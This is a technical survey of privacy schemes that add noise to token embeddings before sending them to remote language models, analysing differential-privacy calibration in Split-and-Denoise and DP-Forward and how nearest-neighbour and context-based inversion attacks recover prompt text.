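# Recovering text from noised input embeddings sent to remote language models

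## What is sent to the model, who can read it, and how noise is meant to hide it

When someone uses a large language model, their prompt is usually sent to a provider whose servers compute the reply. Encryption protects the prompt in transit and in storage, but not while the model is processing it. Methods for computing on encrypted text exist, but Mai, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Split-and-Denoise*, judge them impractical for large models because of the overhead. So anyone who runs the server, or has broken into it, can read the prompt during processing.

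One proposed remedy is to run the model's first step, which turns words into lists of numbers called embedding vectors, on the user's own machine. The user adds random noise to the vectors and sends them in place of the text, in the hope that the remote model can still use them but a snooper cannot. Changing the input to hide the text while keeping it usable is called obfuscation, and trying to recover the original words from the vectors is called an inversion attack. Noise also reduces utility, meaning how well the remote model does its task, which limits how much noise a user can add.

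### From a sentence to a grid of numbers

NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings*, a documentation page for the company's model-serving software, uses the prompt "Tell me about France's capital." as its worked example, with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the model. A program called a tokenizer first splits the sentence into tokens, which are the words, word fragments and punctuation marks that a language model processes. This prompt has about seven: "Tell", "me", "about", "France", "'s", "capital" and the full stop. Each token has a number in the model's vocabulary, which has 128,256 entries in this family of models. That number identifies one row of the embedding table, which stores a fixed vector for every token. In this model, each vector contains 4,096 numbers.

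The rest of the model takes only the grid of vectors as input, one row per token, so a server can accept the grid directly instead of text. *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, a manual page for the widely used open-source inference server vLLM, explains how to send one. In NVIDIA's example, the client loads the embedding layer on the user's side, looks up the rows, packs them into a string and posts it with the text field left empty. The client also wraps the question in the model's chat template, so the grid contains a few extra rows for the markers that show whose turn it is.

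The user's share of the work is small, and a laptop can easily hold the embedding table. In *Reconstruction Attack-Resistant Inference Paradigm for LLM Cloud Services*, Ye, Luo and colleagues report that the embedding layer of Llama-3-8B takes 0.98 GB of memory, compared with about 4 GB for the model's first ten layers. The reply comes back from NVIDIA's server as ordinary text, so anyone who can read the server's output can read the sentence about Paris, even if the user added noise to the prompt.

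Anyone who has the embedding table can recover the prompt from the clean vectors in the worked example by looking up each vector, because the same token always gives the same row and different tokens give different rows. The client downloads the table from a public repository, and anyone else can do the same. NVIDIA describes prompt embeddings as "a secure alternative to traditional text prompts", but for these clean vectors that holds only against an observer who doesn't have the table.

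A test reported in *DP-Forward* (2023) supports this argument. It used BERT, an older Google language model whose table is public, with two sets of film reviews and one of question pairs. The nearest-neighbour attack decoded each vector, one position at a time, to the closest row in the table. On vectors without noise, its token recovery rate, the share of tokens the attacker gets exactly right, was 100 per cent for all three datasets. (Papers also call this figure attack success rate or top-1 accuracy.) The rate stayed at 100 per cent when the model had been through differentially private training, because that training protects the training data, not the user's prompt.

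Small distortions don't help much either, because the rows of the table lie far apart. Ye and colleagues tested this by taking a random weighted average of the vectors of several randomly chosen tokens, then finding the nearest token in the whole vocabulary. If the space were crowded, that would often be an unrelated token. With up to eight tokens, across four open models, the nearest token was almost always one of those averaged, and for three of the four models this still held with 32. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) argues that nearest-neighbour matching is very reliable because token vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another.

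Researchers already knew that embeddings leak text. In *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, Song and Raghunathan (2020) attacked sentence embeddings, which are a harder target because each one compresses a whole sentence into a single vector. They recovered between 50 and 70 per cent of the input words, as an unordered set. They warned against assuming that an embedding is safe because it looks like abstract numbers, left the recovery of exact sequences as an open problem, and suggested using language modelling to tackle it. Attackers with a model's full weights have since recovered much more. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) reports a method that reconstructed 100 out of 100 ten-token prompts exactly from the output of the model's last layer, and *What Does the Server See?* (2026) describes a faster attack that solves for every position at once.

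### The attacker

The main attacker considered here sees the noised embeddings, which are the token vectors after the user has added random noise, and has the model's embedding table. This attacker does not have the model's other weights, does not know what kind of noise the user added or how much, and has no examples of noised vectors paired with the original text. (An attacker who can run the obfuscation on text of their own choosing can make such pairs, which researchers call shadow data.) *BeamClean* (Kale, Mylonakis and colleagues, 2025) defines this attacker and presents an attack for this setting that combines a model of the noise with a language model.

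The paper describes two situations in which an intruder could have the embedding table but not the full model. In the first, the intruder gains access to the server's computing infrastructure and captures the incoming vectors, but only part of the model. In the second, the server hosts fine-tuned variants of a shared base model. Companies often make these variants with LoRA, which trains a small set of add-on weights and usually leaves the embedding layer unchanged. One server can host many variants that all use the same embedding table, so an intruder may have the right table while knowing nothing about a particular customer's add-on weights.

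The most realistic assumption is that the attacker has the embedding table. Users embed their own text, so every user must have a copy of the table, even if the provider keeps the rest of the model secret. The assumption that the attacker lacks the model's other weights is more doubtful. If the base is an open model such as Llama, anyone who can download the table can also download the other layers, and only the add-on stays private.

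The noise settings are even harder to keep secret, because the client software has to contain them and some of the vectors may reveal them. On one of vLLM's two routes, the caller must include the chat template in the vectors. If the client also adds noise to the template's vectors, an attacker who guesses the template can subtract the clean vectors to get samples of the noise.

Ye and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, a malicious provider that has all the weights and can produce any number of labelled examples if it knows the obfuscation method. Results for the weaker attacker, an intruder with only the embedding table, are therefore a lower bound. The provider can read any prompt the intruder can, and may succeed where the intruder fails.

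### Adding noise, and calibrating it

The basic defence is one line of arithmetic. For a token with clean vector x, the user draws a random vector n and sends

y = x + n

with a fresh draw for every token. Most of the schemes that claim a formal guarantee use input-independent noise, drawn from the same distribution whatever the text is. How large n should be is a question for differential privacy, a mathematical definition of what it means for a randomised output to give little away about its input. In the local version, the one that applies here, users randomise their own data before it leaves their hands, because they do not trust the server.

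A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-local differential privacy if, for any two inputs x and x′ and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

Anything the observer sees must be nearly as likely to come from x′ as from x. The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two likelihoods, and a smaller ε means more noise and a stronger guarantee. The second parameter, δ (delta), is a small allowance for outcomes that exceed this limit, and a typical value is 10⁻⁵. When δ is zero, the limit always holds.

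The amount of noise needed for a given ε depends on the sensitivity, which is the largest distance between two inputs that the noise must make hard to tell apart. For hiding which token is at one position, the sensitivity is the distance between the two rows of the embedding table that are farthest apart. It is written Δ₁ when distance is the sum of the absolute differences over all coordinates, and Δ₂ when it is the straight-line distance. Hiding the whole prompt at once increases the sensitivity, and the noise has to increase with it.

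The coordinate-wise Laplace mechanism adds independent noise to each number in the vector, drawn from a Laplace distribution (a sharp peak at zero with exponential tails) of scale

b = Δ₁ / ε.

Boston University's lecture notes *Introduction to Differential Privacy* give the standard theorem that this achieves ε-differential privacy with δ = 0. The noise in each coordinate has density proportional to exp(−|n|/b), so the ratio of the density of y under x to its density under x′ is the exponential of a sum, over the coordinates, of (|y − x′| − |y − x|)/b. Each term is at most |x − x′|/b, so the sum is at most Δ₁/b, which is ε.

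The classical Gaussian mechanism draws the noise from a normal distribution instead, with variance

σ² = 2 ln(1.25/δ) · Δ₂² / ε².

The choice between Laplace and Gaussian noise matters a great deal when vectors are long. Suppose the two farthest rows in a 4,096-dimensional table differ by the same amount a in every coordinate. Then Δ₁ is 4,096a, while Δ₂ is only 64a. For ε close to 1, the Laplace noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of about 5,800a. With δ at 10⁻⁵, the Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of about 310a. Both are far larger than the difference they are meant to hide. This largely explains why experiments on embeddings so often use an ε of 8 or 15 rather than the usual textbook value near 1.

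Those larger values of ε are a problem for the Gaussian mechanism because the formula above has been proven only for ε below 1. The formula shrinks σ in proportion to 1/ε. In *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, Balle and Wang (2018) proved that for large ε any valid Gaussian noise must have σ of at least Δ₂/√(2ε). This bound falls much more slowly than 1/ε, so the formula eventually prescribes too little noise as ε grows.

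They also derived an exact test for whether a given σ delivers a given ε and δ. With δ set to 10⁻⁵, noise chosen by the classical formula narrowly passes this test at ε = 8. It fails at ε = 15, where the true δ is about 2 × 10⁻⁴, more than twenty times the intended value. An ε above 1 taken from the classical formula therefore specifies an amount of noise, but whether that noise provides the stated guarantee must be checked separately. *DP-Forward* uses the formula with ε above 1 for its comparison baseline and acknowledges that the theory does not cover this.

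### What ε does and does not measure

The parameter ε limits a likelihood ratio. Suppose an attacker is deciding between "France" and "Spain" at the fourth position of the prompt. With δ = 0, seeing the noised vector can multiply the odds between the two by at most e^ε. For ε = 1 that limit is about 2.7, so the attacker learns little. The limit is about 3,000 for ε = 8 and about 3.3 million for ε = 15.

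None of these can be converted into a recovery rate by a fixed rule, because the attacker's final confidence depends on the starting odds as well as on the factor. Suppose ε is 8 and the attacker starts out considering all 128,256 tokens equally likely. Seeing the noised vector can then raise the attacker's confidence in the right token to at most 2.3 per cent. If the attacker starts with only two equally likely candidates, the limit is 99.97 per cent, with the same noise and the same ε. At many positions in a text, a reader could narrow the choice to a handful of words before looking at any vector.

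The recovery rate can also differ from what ε suggests for two other reasons. The guarantee describes the two tokens farthest apart in the embedding table, and most pairs are closer together and so harder to distinguish than ε implies. The guarantee also covers every possible attack, while a recovery rate measures how well one attack worked on one set of texts, so a low rate may only mean that the attack was poor.

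The same ε can also mean very different protection in two papers, depending on whether it applies to each token or to the whole prompt. If ε is 8 per token, the combined ε for two completely different seven-token prompts is 56, which for practical purposes is no guarantee.

The guarantee is stronger than a test result in that it holds even if the attacker knows the noise distribution, and no later computation on the noised vectors can weaken it. An attacker can use a language model to infer more from the vectors, but only within the limit set by a valid ε, which is loose when ε is large.

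### The nearest-neighbour attack

Most papers in this area have measured that room with the nearest-neighbour attack. For each noised vector y, the attacker computes the distance to every row of the table and picks the token w whose vector x_w makes

‖y − x_w‖

smallest. Details vary. *Privacy from Symmetry* describes a version that compares angles in place of distances, which gives the same ranking if all the rows have the same length. *Token-Level Privacy in Large Language Models* (2025) counts a success when the original token is anywhere among the five nearest, a looser standard than the exact match that defines the token recovery rate.

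Simple as it is, under certain conditions no attack can do better. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the token was w, given that the attacker has seen y, is proportional to

p(w) · exp(−‖y − x_w‖² / 2σ²)

when the noise is Gaussian with the same variance σ² in every coordinate and for every token. Here p(w) is how likely the token was before anyone looked at the vector. If all tokens are equally likely, p(w) is a constant and drops out. The exponential shrinks as the distance grows, so the most probable token is the nearest one. The attacker doesn't even need to know σ, since it changes how confident the guess should be and not which token wins. Under coordinate-wise Laplace noise the same reasoning leads to a different distance, the sum of absolute differences, and the ordinary nearest neighbour becomes an approximation.

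The attack also tolerates more noise than one might expect. It prefers another token to the true one only if the noise moves y more than halfway towards that token's embedding, and only the component of the noise in that direction matters. If the two embeddings are a distance D apart and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in each dimension, this happens with probability Φ(−D/2σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, regardless of the number of dimensions.

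If σ is a tenth of D, the distance between tokens, in a 4,096-dimensional table, the noise vector is about 6.4 times as long as D. The noised point is then far from every token's embedding, including the original. Even so, another token at least D from the original is closer to the noised point than the original is less than once in three million tries. If all 128,255 other tokens are at least that far away, an attacker who picks the nearest token still recovers more than 96 per cent of the tokens.

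If σ is raised to a third of D, a given rival token is nearer to the noised vector than the true token about 7 per cent of the time. A nearest-neighbour search over a full vocabulary then usually fails, because thousands of rivals will be nearer than the true token. If the vectors are equally long and exactly at right angles, the search is correct roughly one time in a hundred. A defender who ran only this test would conclude that the prompt was safe, but an attacker who had already narrowed the choice to "France" or "Spain" would pick correctly 93 per cent of the time from the same noised vector.

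The optimality result has a gap at just this point, because tokens in real text are not equally likely. After "Tell me about", and before "'s capital", a country is far more probable than a semicolon. Putting p(w) back into the formula, the best guess is the token that minimises

‖y − x_w‖² / 2σ² − ln p(w)

so that a likely word can win over a slightly nearer but absurd one. A language model can supply p(w), and for a whole sequence this is the language-model prior: the probability the model gives to the tokens before anyone looks at the noised vectors. Using it has two costs that the plain nearest-neighbour attack avoids. The noise level σ no longer cancels, because it sets how much weight the distance gets against the prior, so an attacker who does not know the noise has to estimate it. And the positions no longer separate, since the probability of each word depends on its neighbours, which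 are hidden under noise of their own.

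## Split-and-Denoise: Laplacian noise tested against nearest-neighbour decoding

Split-and-Denoise (Mai et al., ICML 2024) adds noise to token vectors on the user's machine and corrects for it there after the remote model replies. Split-and-Denoise tests token recovery only with the nearest-neighbour attack. The noise is Laplacian, but it differs from the coordinate-wise Laplace noise described above and has a weaker kind of guarantee.

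### A guarantee that weakens with distance

Ordinary local differential privacy treats all pairs of tokens alike. "France" must be as hard to tell from a semicolon as from "Spain". Feyisetan, Drake and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving Textual Analysis via Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations*, rejected this for text, because a word must then have a fair chance of turning into any other word, however unrelated, and little meaning survives. They used metric differential privacy, usually written d_χ-privacy, in which the bound depends on the distance d(x, x′) between the two inputs:

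Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(η·d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

Nearby tokens stay hard to tell apart, but distant ones may be easy to distinguish. If every pair of different tokens is at distance 1, the definition reduces to ordinary local differential privacy. Qu, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Language Understanding with Privacy-Preserving BERT*, write the parameter as η to distinguish it from ε. Because η is a privacy loss per unit of distance, its value means little without knowing the distances between tokens.

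Chatzikokolakis and colleagues proposed the general definition in 2013, according to *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (2022). Its best-known early use was to protect location data, in *Geo-Indistinguishability* (Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012). In the paper's example, someone in Paris asks a server for nearby restaurants and sends a blurred location. The guarantee is strong within a kilometre, so the server cannot work out the user's district. It weakens with distance, and over a thousand kilometres the server may learn that the user is in Paris and not London, which it needs to know to suggest nearby restaurants.

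Feyisetan and colleagues applied the idea to words. They considered a company that collects one word from each user and passes the words to an analyst, who might identify people by their vocabulary. They wanted to preserve the general meaning. In a private prompt, however, the general meaning is often what the user wants to hide. A guarantee that makes "depression" hard to tell from "anxiety" still lets a reader learn that the prompt is about mental illness. Feyisetan and colleagues state that they do not claim a privacy guarantee in the classical sense.

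### Noise with a random direction and a random length

To satisfy the definition for straight-line distance, the user adds a noise vector z with density proportional to

exp(−η‖z‖).

The bound follows from the triangle inequality. The density of a noised vector y under x, divided by its density under x′, is exp(η(‖y − x′‖ − ‖y − x‖)). The difference between the two lengths is at most ‖x − x′‖, so the ratio is at most exp(η‖x − x′‖). For a sequence of tokens, the bound uses the sum of the distances at all positions.

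To draw the noise, the client generates d independent normal numbers, where d is the dimension of the embedding, and divides the resulting vector by its length to get a random direction. It then multiplies that direction by a length drawn from a Gamma distribution with shape d and scale 1/η. This length has mean d/η and standard deviation (√d)/η. For the base version of BERT, d is 768, so at η = 500 the noise has a mean length of about 1.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.06. Almost no draw is close to zero, even though the density is highest there, because the volume of a thin shell at radius r grows as r^(d−1).

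Andrés and colleagues warn that adding Laplace noise to each coordinate separately does not produce this distribution. At η = 500, independent Laplace noise of scale 1/η in each of 768 coordinates would have a total length of about 0.08, roughly one-twentieth that of the spherical noise. It would satisfy a guarantee that measures distance as the sum of absolute coordinate differences. To give the same guarantee for straight-line distance, the coordinate-wise noise needs a scale of √d/η, which makes it about 1.4 times as long as the spherical noise.

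Because the noise is spherically symmetric, the likelihood of token w depends only on ‖y − x_w‖, and it falls as that distance grows. The attacker's maximum-likelihood guess is therefore the nearest row of the embedding table for any η, as with Gaussian noise.

### What a length of 1.5 does to a token

Qu and colleagues found that the distance between BERT's token vectors averages less than 2. Although noise of length 1.5 is nearly as long, it moves a token's vector only slightly towards another token's, and only movement in that direction affects the attack.

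Asghar, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *d_X-Privacy for Text and the Curse of Dimensionality*, worked out how small the noise is in any fixed direction. The noise has length about d/η, and the cosine of its angle with that direction is typically about 1/√d, so its component there is about √d/η. At η = 500 in BERT's space this is 0.055. A rival embedding 1.5 away becomes the nearest neighbour only if the component towards it exceeds 0.75, which is more than thirteen standard deviations. Even a rival at a distance of 0.5 would become the nearest neighbour only about three times in a million.

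This is why the values of η in this literature are so high. For noise of length 1.5, η must be 1.3 for a two-dimensional map, 500 for BERT and about 2,700 for a model with 4,096-dimensional vectors. The attack's success depends on the component of the noise that points towards a rival embedding. Keeping that component constant requires η to grow only with the square root of the dimension, from 500 for BERT to about 1,150 for the larger model.

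Experiments show a similar rise. Feyisetan and colleagues noised each word 1,000 times, decoded each result to the nearest word and counted how often the original came back, which gives the word's nearest-neighbour recovery rate. With 50-dimensional GloVe word vectors, no word came back more than 500 times at a parameter of 5. Qu and colleagues met the same criterion in BERT's 768 dimensions at η = 75. Some of that gap arises because words are spaced differently in the two embedding tables.

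At such values the formal guarantee is almost meaningless. For two tokens 1.5 apart and η = 50, the bound on the likelihood ratio is e^75. The ratio reaches this bound only when the noise points directly away from the other token, and in 768 dimensions the noise is nearly always close to perpendicular. The typical ratio is then about e^(η²D²/2d), where D is the distance between the tokens, or roughly 40 here. So the vectors may protect a token quite well in practice at η = 50, but because of the geometry of the embedding table rather than the formal guarantee.

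The geometry also means that noise rarely replaces a word with a near-synonym. Asghar and colleagues ran the word-replacement scheme on 5,000 random words and found that it returned either the original or a word outside the 100 nearest neighbours, and seldom anything in between. They compare the original word to Hawaii. Adding noise to a location there gives a point in the ocean, and the nearest state is still Hawaii, whereas a noised location in Kansas may well fall in a neighbouring state. In a high-dimensional embedding table, nearly every word is as isolated as Hawaii. In their example, a made-up clinic note, "depression" became "evanston", while "Maria", "patient", "clinic", "diagnosed" and "medication" were unchanged.

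### BERT under this noise in 2021

Qu and colleagues had already applied the noise to BERT's token vectors and measured its effect on both privacy and accuracy. The task in the table is to judge whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. BERT gets 92.9 per cent right on clean text, and guessing gets about half. For the last column, they first trained BERT further on noised public text to predict the original tokens.

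| η | Mean noise length | Tokens recovered by nearest neighbour | Accuracy on noised vectors | Accuracy after denoising training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15.4 | 1.5% | 51.3% | 53.6% |
| 75 | 10.2 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 60.9% |
| 100 | 7.7 | 34.0% | 53.0% | 70.4% |
| 125 | 6.1 | 63.5% | 56.1% | 78.1% |
| 150 | 5.1 | 85.0% | 56.7% | 84.0% |
| 175 | 4.4 | 95.1% | 59.8% | 86.9% |

Without the extra training, BERT's accuracy is close to chance even at η = 175, where the attacker recovers 95 per cent of the tokens. Qu and colleagues also tried replacing each noised vector with its nearest token before running the model, which raised accuracy at η = 175 from 59.8 to 91.5 per cent. This replacement is the nearest-neighbour attack, so a server can restore most of the model's usefulness by first recovering the prompt.

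Denoising training gives a slightly better trade-off between accuracy and privacy. At η = 100, accuracy is 70 per cent and the attacker recovers a third of the tokens. No setting in the table combines accuracy near the clean level with a low recovery rate.

### How Split-and-Denoise works

Mai and colleagues tried to avoid this trade-off by moving the repair to the user's machine. That machine looks up the token vectors, adds the spherical noise, and then shortens any noised vector longer than the longest row of the table. This clipping uses only the noised vector, so it cannot weaken the guarantee, and it makes the later repair easier.

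The server runs the remaining layers on what it receives and returns a single vector meant to summarise the text. The user feeds this vector into a denoiser, a small transformer that also takes the noised token vectors and the exact noise the user added. The denoiser estimates the summary vector that the clean text would have produced. A simple classifier then uses that estimate for the task.

The server trains the denoiser before users download it, so their text is not used in training. It takes nearly 100,000 examples from 20 public datasets, adds artificial noise, and runs the large model on the clean and noised versions. It then trains the denoiser to minimise the squared difference between the denoised output and the clean output. For BERT base, this took 5.7 hours on one graphics card.

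The design relies on the user knowing the noise and the server not knowing it. Mai and colleagues tested this by training a denoiser for the server without access to the noise. It did clearly worse than the user's, and they took this as a sign that the server could not work out private information. They also proved a lower bound on the error of any unbiased server-side denoiser, but the bound has e^(ηB) − 1 in its denominator, where B is the largest distance between tokens. At η = 100 and distances near 1, the bound is practically zero. The poor result from one trained denoiser is also weak evidence, since Qu and colleagues trained a server-side BERT to cope with the same kind of noise.

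The scheme requires little computation. Mai and colleagues report 0.03 seconds of computation for a 128-token input to BERT base, against 420 seconds for one encryption-based method they compared. For the largest GPT-2 model, the user does about 5 per cent of the computation needed to run the whole model locally. That share includes running a denoiser, which grows with the server's model. *Privacy from Symmetry* objects to this growth, and Mai and colleagues acknowledge the problem.

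### How useful the repaired output is

The experiments used models from the BERT, GPT-2 and T5 families, with 60 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The four tasks were judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), whether two questions (QQP) or two news sentences (MRPC) mean the same, and whether one text follows from another (RTE). Mai and colleagues report average accuracy losses of 4.3 to 5.3 per cent compared with no noise.

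Those losses look small partly because the models, which had no task-specific training, did not score high even without noise. On the question pairs, BERT base scored 72.8 per cent without noise, 68.8 per cent at η = 500 and 66.7 per cent at η = 100. Qu and colleagues' models scored 63.18 per cent on the same task at several heavy noise levels, which suggests that they were giving every pair the same answer. If the two test sets have the same balance of answers, BERT base at η = 100 keeps only about a third of its advantage over a constant answer.

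AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, is a better measure for such tasks. Random guessing scores 0.5. The table shows the middle-sized model of each family, with ranges across the three noise levels tested.

| Model and task | η | AUC, noise only | AUC, Split-and-Denoise |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, question pairs | 50 to 500 | 0.51–0.56 | 0.67–0.69 |
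| GPT-2 medium, news sentences | 1 to 100 | 0.52–0.53 | 0.55–0.58 |
| T5 base, entailment | 0.001 to 0.1 | 0.51–0.54 | 0.56–0.61 |

The denoiser helps in every row, and the headline improvement of over 10 per cent on average is in this measure. Even with the denoiser, the results for GPT-2 and T5 are not far above chance. T5's values of η are much lower because its token vectors lie much farther apart.

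One result casts doubt on how much the server contributes. With BERT base on the question pairs, AUC was still 0.65 at η = 0.01, against 0.67 at η = 50. At η = 0.01 the noise vector has a length of about 77,000, so after clipping the server receives an essentially random direction, and its reply can contain almost no information about the text. The denoiser, however, receives both the noised vectors and the noise, whose difference is the clean input. At this setting the small local model must account for nearly all of the performance, and the user could have done without the server.

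The design suits classification and similarity tasks, where the user needs only one vector back and a moderate error matters only if it pushes the example across a decision boundary. Text generation is harder because the model uses each token it predicts as input for the next, so an early error distorts everything after it. Mai and colleagues doubt that a single general denoiser could correct this. Even if each token were right 99 per cent of the time, only about one in seven 200-token replies would be free of errors. The user would also have to either denoise after every token, with a round trip to the server each time, or let the server continue from uncorrected output.

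Model size is another obstacle. When Mai and colleagues tried LLaMA and the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model, denoising moved the vectors closer to the clean ones, but task accuracy still needed improvement. They suspect that larger models transform the noise in ways that are harder to undo.

### Recovery rates that do not fit the noise formula

Mai and colleagues' nearest-neighbour attack recovered fewer than 1 per cent of tokens against BERT at every η up to 500, and almost none against GPT-2 up to η = 100. They also tried to infer tweet writers' gender from the noised vectors, and the accuracy for BERT stayed around 50 per cent up to η = 1,500.

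The BERT figure conflicts with the earlier measurements. Qu and colleagues recovered 95 per cent of tokens at η = 175, where the noise vector should be almost three times as long as at η = 500. Recovery at η = 500 should also be nearly complete according to the arithmetic above. Both papers describe the same noise density, attack and family of models.

Clipping is one difference, since it shrinks the noised vectors and can bias a search by straight-line distance towards tokens with short vectors. But it leaves directions unchanged, so an attacker could compare angles instead. Clipping also can't explain an odd result for one of Mai and colleagues' comparison methods, which replaces each noised vector with the nearest token. Their description of this method includes no clipping. If the noise at η = 500 had length 1.5, the method would return almost the original text, and the model's output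 would match the clean output. But for BERT base, the measured cosine similarity between the two outputs was 0.47 at η = 50, 100 and 500.

The vectors in these experiments most likely had far more noise than the formula gives for the stated η. If so, the low recovery rates and the modest utility may still both describe the same heavily noised vectors. But a user who sets η to 500 and follows the published formula should not expect a recovery rate below 1 per cent from BERT, and Qu and colleagues' table is a safer guide to the likely rate.

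### What decoding one token at a time leaves out

Under this noise too, an attacker who recovers few tokens when searching the whole vocabulary can still recover many when choosing from a short list. At η = 50, Qu and colleagues' attack recovered 1.5 per cent of tokens, but an attacker who had used context to narrow the choice to two candidates with embeddings 1.5 apart would pick the right one about 91 per cent of the time.

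*On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization* (2024) proves that the best strategy for recovering a single token is to weight each candidate by how common it is. This weighting would change nothing at η = 500, because the noised vector is enough to identify the token. At η = 50, the vector alone typically makes the true token only about 40 times as likely as a candidate at a distance of 1.5, and two words often differ by more than that in how well they fit a sentence.

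An attacker can also use context to fill in tokens that the initial decoding missed. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) studies a related setting where several machines jointly run one model. Its attack first recovers as many tokens as it can, then uses a language model such as GPT-2 to fill in the rest from the surrounding recovered words. A partial recovery rate of 34 per cent, which Qu and colleagues called moderately strong protection, would give such a method a good deal of context.

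A single-vector test also misses what an attacker can learn from repeated text. If a client sends the same text again with fresh noise, an attacker can average the copies. Averaging four copies halves the noise, which is roughly equivalent to raising η from 50 to 100. On Qu and colleagues' figures, that increases nearest-neighbour recovery from 1.5 to about 34 per cent. A client can prevent this by storing the noised vectors and resending them.

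Qu and colleagues said in 2021 that their attack was not comprehensive and left stronger attacks to future work. The Split-and-Denoise experiments of 2023 and 2024 added the gender test but did not include an attack that used neighbouring words to recover tokens. BeamClean's tests addressed that gap in 2025.

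## DP-Forward: Gaussian noise calibrated to a whole sequence

Split-and-Denoise adds noise token by token, and its guarantee weakens as prompts get longer. DP-Forward sets the noise so that a single ε covers the entire prompt. In *DP-Forward*, Du and colleagues use the scheme for both fine-tuning, where a provider adapts a model to a task using people's texts, and inference, where the adapted model handles new requests. They tested it on BERT.

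### Every prompt gets the same length

The user's machine runs the first part of the model, which can be the embedding table alone or the table plus some layers. This produces a matrix X with one row per token. The machine then rescales X so that its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, equals a constant C. Every rescaled matrix lies on a sphere of radius C, so the sensitivity, the maximum distance between the matrices for any two texts, is 2C.

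Rescaling also makes it possible to add noise deeper in the model. Attention, which mixes information between positions, can turn a small change in its input into an arbitrarily large change in its output, so without rescaling there would be no fixed sensitivity for calibrating the noise.

The client then sends

Y = C·X/‖X‖ + Z,

where Z is a matrix of Gaussian noise. To choose its standard deviation σ, Du and colleagues adapt the exact test that Balle and Wang derived. Write r for the ratio 2C/σ. The noise satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if and only if

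Φ(r/2 − ε/r) − e^ε · Φ(−r/2 − ε/r) ≤ δ.

The left side grows with r, so a short numerical search finds the largest r that passes the test, and σ is 2C divided by that r. Unlike the classical formula, this test holds for any ε. With C = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it gives σ = 1.20 at ε = 8 and σ = 0.69 at ε = 16. The classical formula would give only 0.61 at ε = 16.

The noise can also have a shape. Chanyaswad, Dytso and colleagues (2018), in *MVG Mechanism*, proposed drawing it from a matrix Gaussian distribution:

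Z = U·Z′·Vᵀ,

where Z′ contains independent standard normal numbers, U sets how the noise varies across rows and V across columns. A user can then put less noise on the rows or columns that matter most to the task. Du and colleagues proved that the guarantee depends only on the direction with the least noise, where the standard deviation must be at least 2C/r. Any extra noise in other directions is unnecessary, so they gave every entry the same independent noise. Their matrix mechanism then becomes Balle and Wang's mechanism applied to one long vector.

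DP-Forward adds far less noise than the 2018 method, because the 2018 method's noise grows with the size of the matrix. For 128 tokens, 768 dimensions and ε = 8, Du and colleagues report a noise variance above 10⁸ for the 2018 method and about 0.6 for DP-Forward.

### One ε per token or one ε per prompt

Suppose a scheme gives each token its own ε of 8.5, and a prompt has 32 tokens. The noise is independent at each position, so the likelihood of the whole output is a product of 32 factors. Replacing the prompt with a completely different one can change each factor by up to e^8.5. The bound for the prompt is therefore

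8.5 × 32 = 272.

*The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* gives the general proof and adds that word-by-word noise offers no guarantee between texts of different lengths, because the number of vectors reveals the length. The totals can be much larger for documents. In *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025), an ε of 1 per word becomes a total of 208 for a review of average length.

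The figure of 272 is the basic bound, which holds for any kind of noise, but Gaussian noise allows a tighter one. If each token has the ratio r, the ratio for n tokens is r√n, by the composition rule in *Gaussian Differential Private Bootstrap by Subsampling* (2025). An ε of 8.5 corresponds to r = 1.75, so the ratio for 32 tokens is 9.9. The conversion in *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) turns this into an ε of about 90 for the prompt, with δ still at 10⁻⁵.

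An ε of 90 still gives no protection. Suppose an attacker must choose between two equally likely prompts that differ as much as possible at every position. The attacker is right with probability Φ(r/2), where r is the ratio for the whole prompt. Under the per-token scheme, the attacker is wrong about once in three million tries. If the ε of 8.5 instead applies to the whole prompt, r is 1.75 and the attacker is right at most 81 per cent of the time, even with the help of a language model.

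Calibrating to the whole sequence makes the noise √32, or about 5.7, times as large relative to each token's vector. At that level, by a standard result on Gaussian channels, the server receives at most about 0.55 bits of information about the prompt on average. This can be enough for a yes-or-no task such as judging whether a review is positive, if the user's machine has already computed most of the answer. It is far too little for writing a reply. In *DeepInvert*, Huang, Hong and Wei (2026) recovered at most about 8 per cent of tokens at ε = 15, but the model's task performance was near zero.

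Du and colleagues also offer a token-level variant for users who run only the embedding table. It scales each row to length C separately, and its guarantee covers two prompts that differ in a single token. At the same nominal ε, it raises accuracy on IMDb, a set of long film reviews, from 50 per cent (chance) to about 70 per cent.

Some of that gain may come from a calibration error. The calibration sets the sensitivity to C, but replacing one token can move a row of length C by as much as 2C. If the old and new rows are at right angles, the distance is about 1.4C, and noise labelled ε = 8 then gives a true ε of about 12.

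### Sending the same prompt again

A sequence-level guarantee covers one transmission. If the client sends the same prompt k times with fresh noise, the basic rule again adds the ε values, so 32 transmissions at ε = 8.5 give a total of 272. As with Split-and-Denoise, an attacker can average the k copies, which divides the noise variance by k and multiplies r by √k. For Gaussian noise, no other way of combining the copies does better. After 32 copies, an attacker choosing between two prompts is again wrong only about once in three million tries.

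Repeats are common because many chat clients resend the whole conversation with every turn. *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (2026) measured the effect on disguised business figures. Sixty firms each asked 16 questions that all included the same product's price and cost. The attacker recovered more as the questions accumulated if the client drew a new secret for each one, but recovery stayed close to the single-question level if the client reused one secret.

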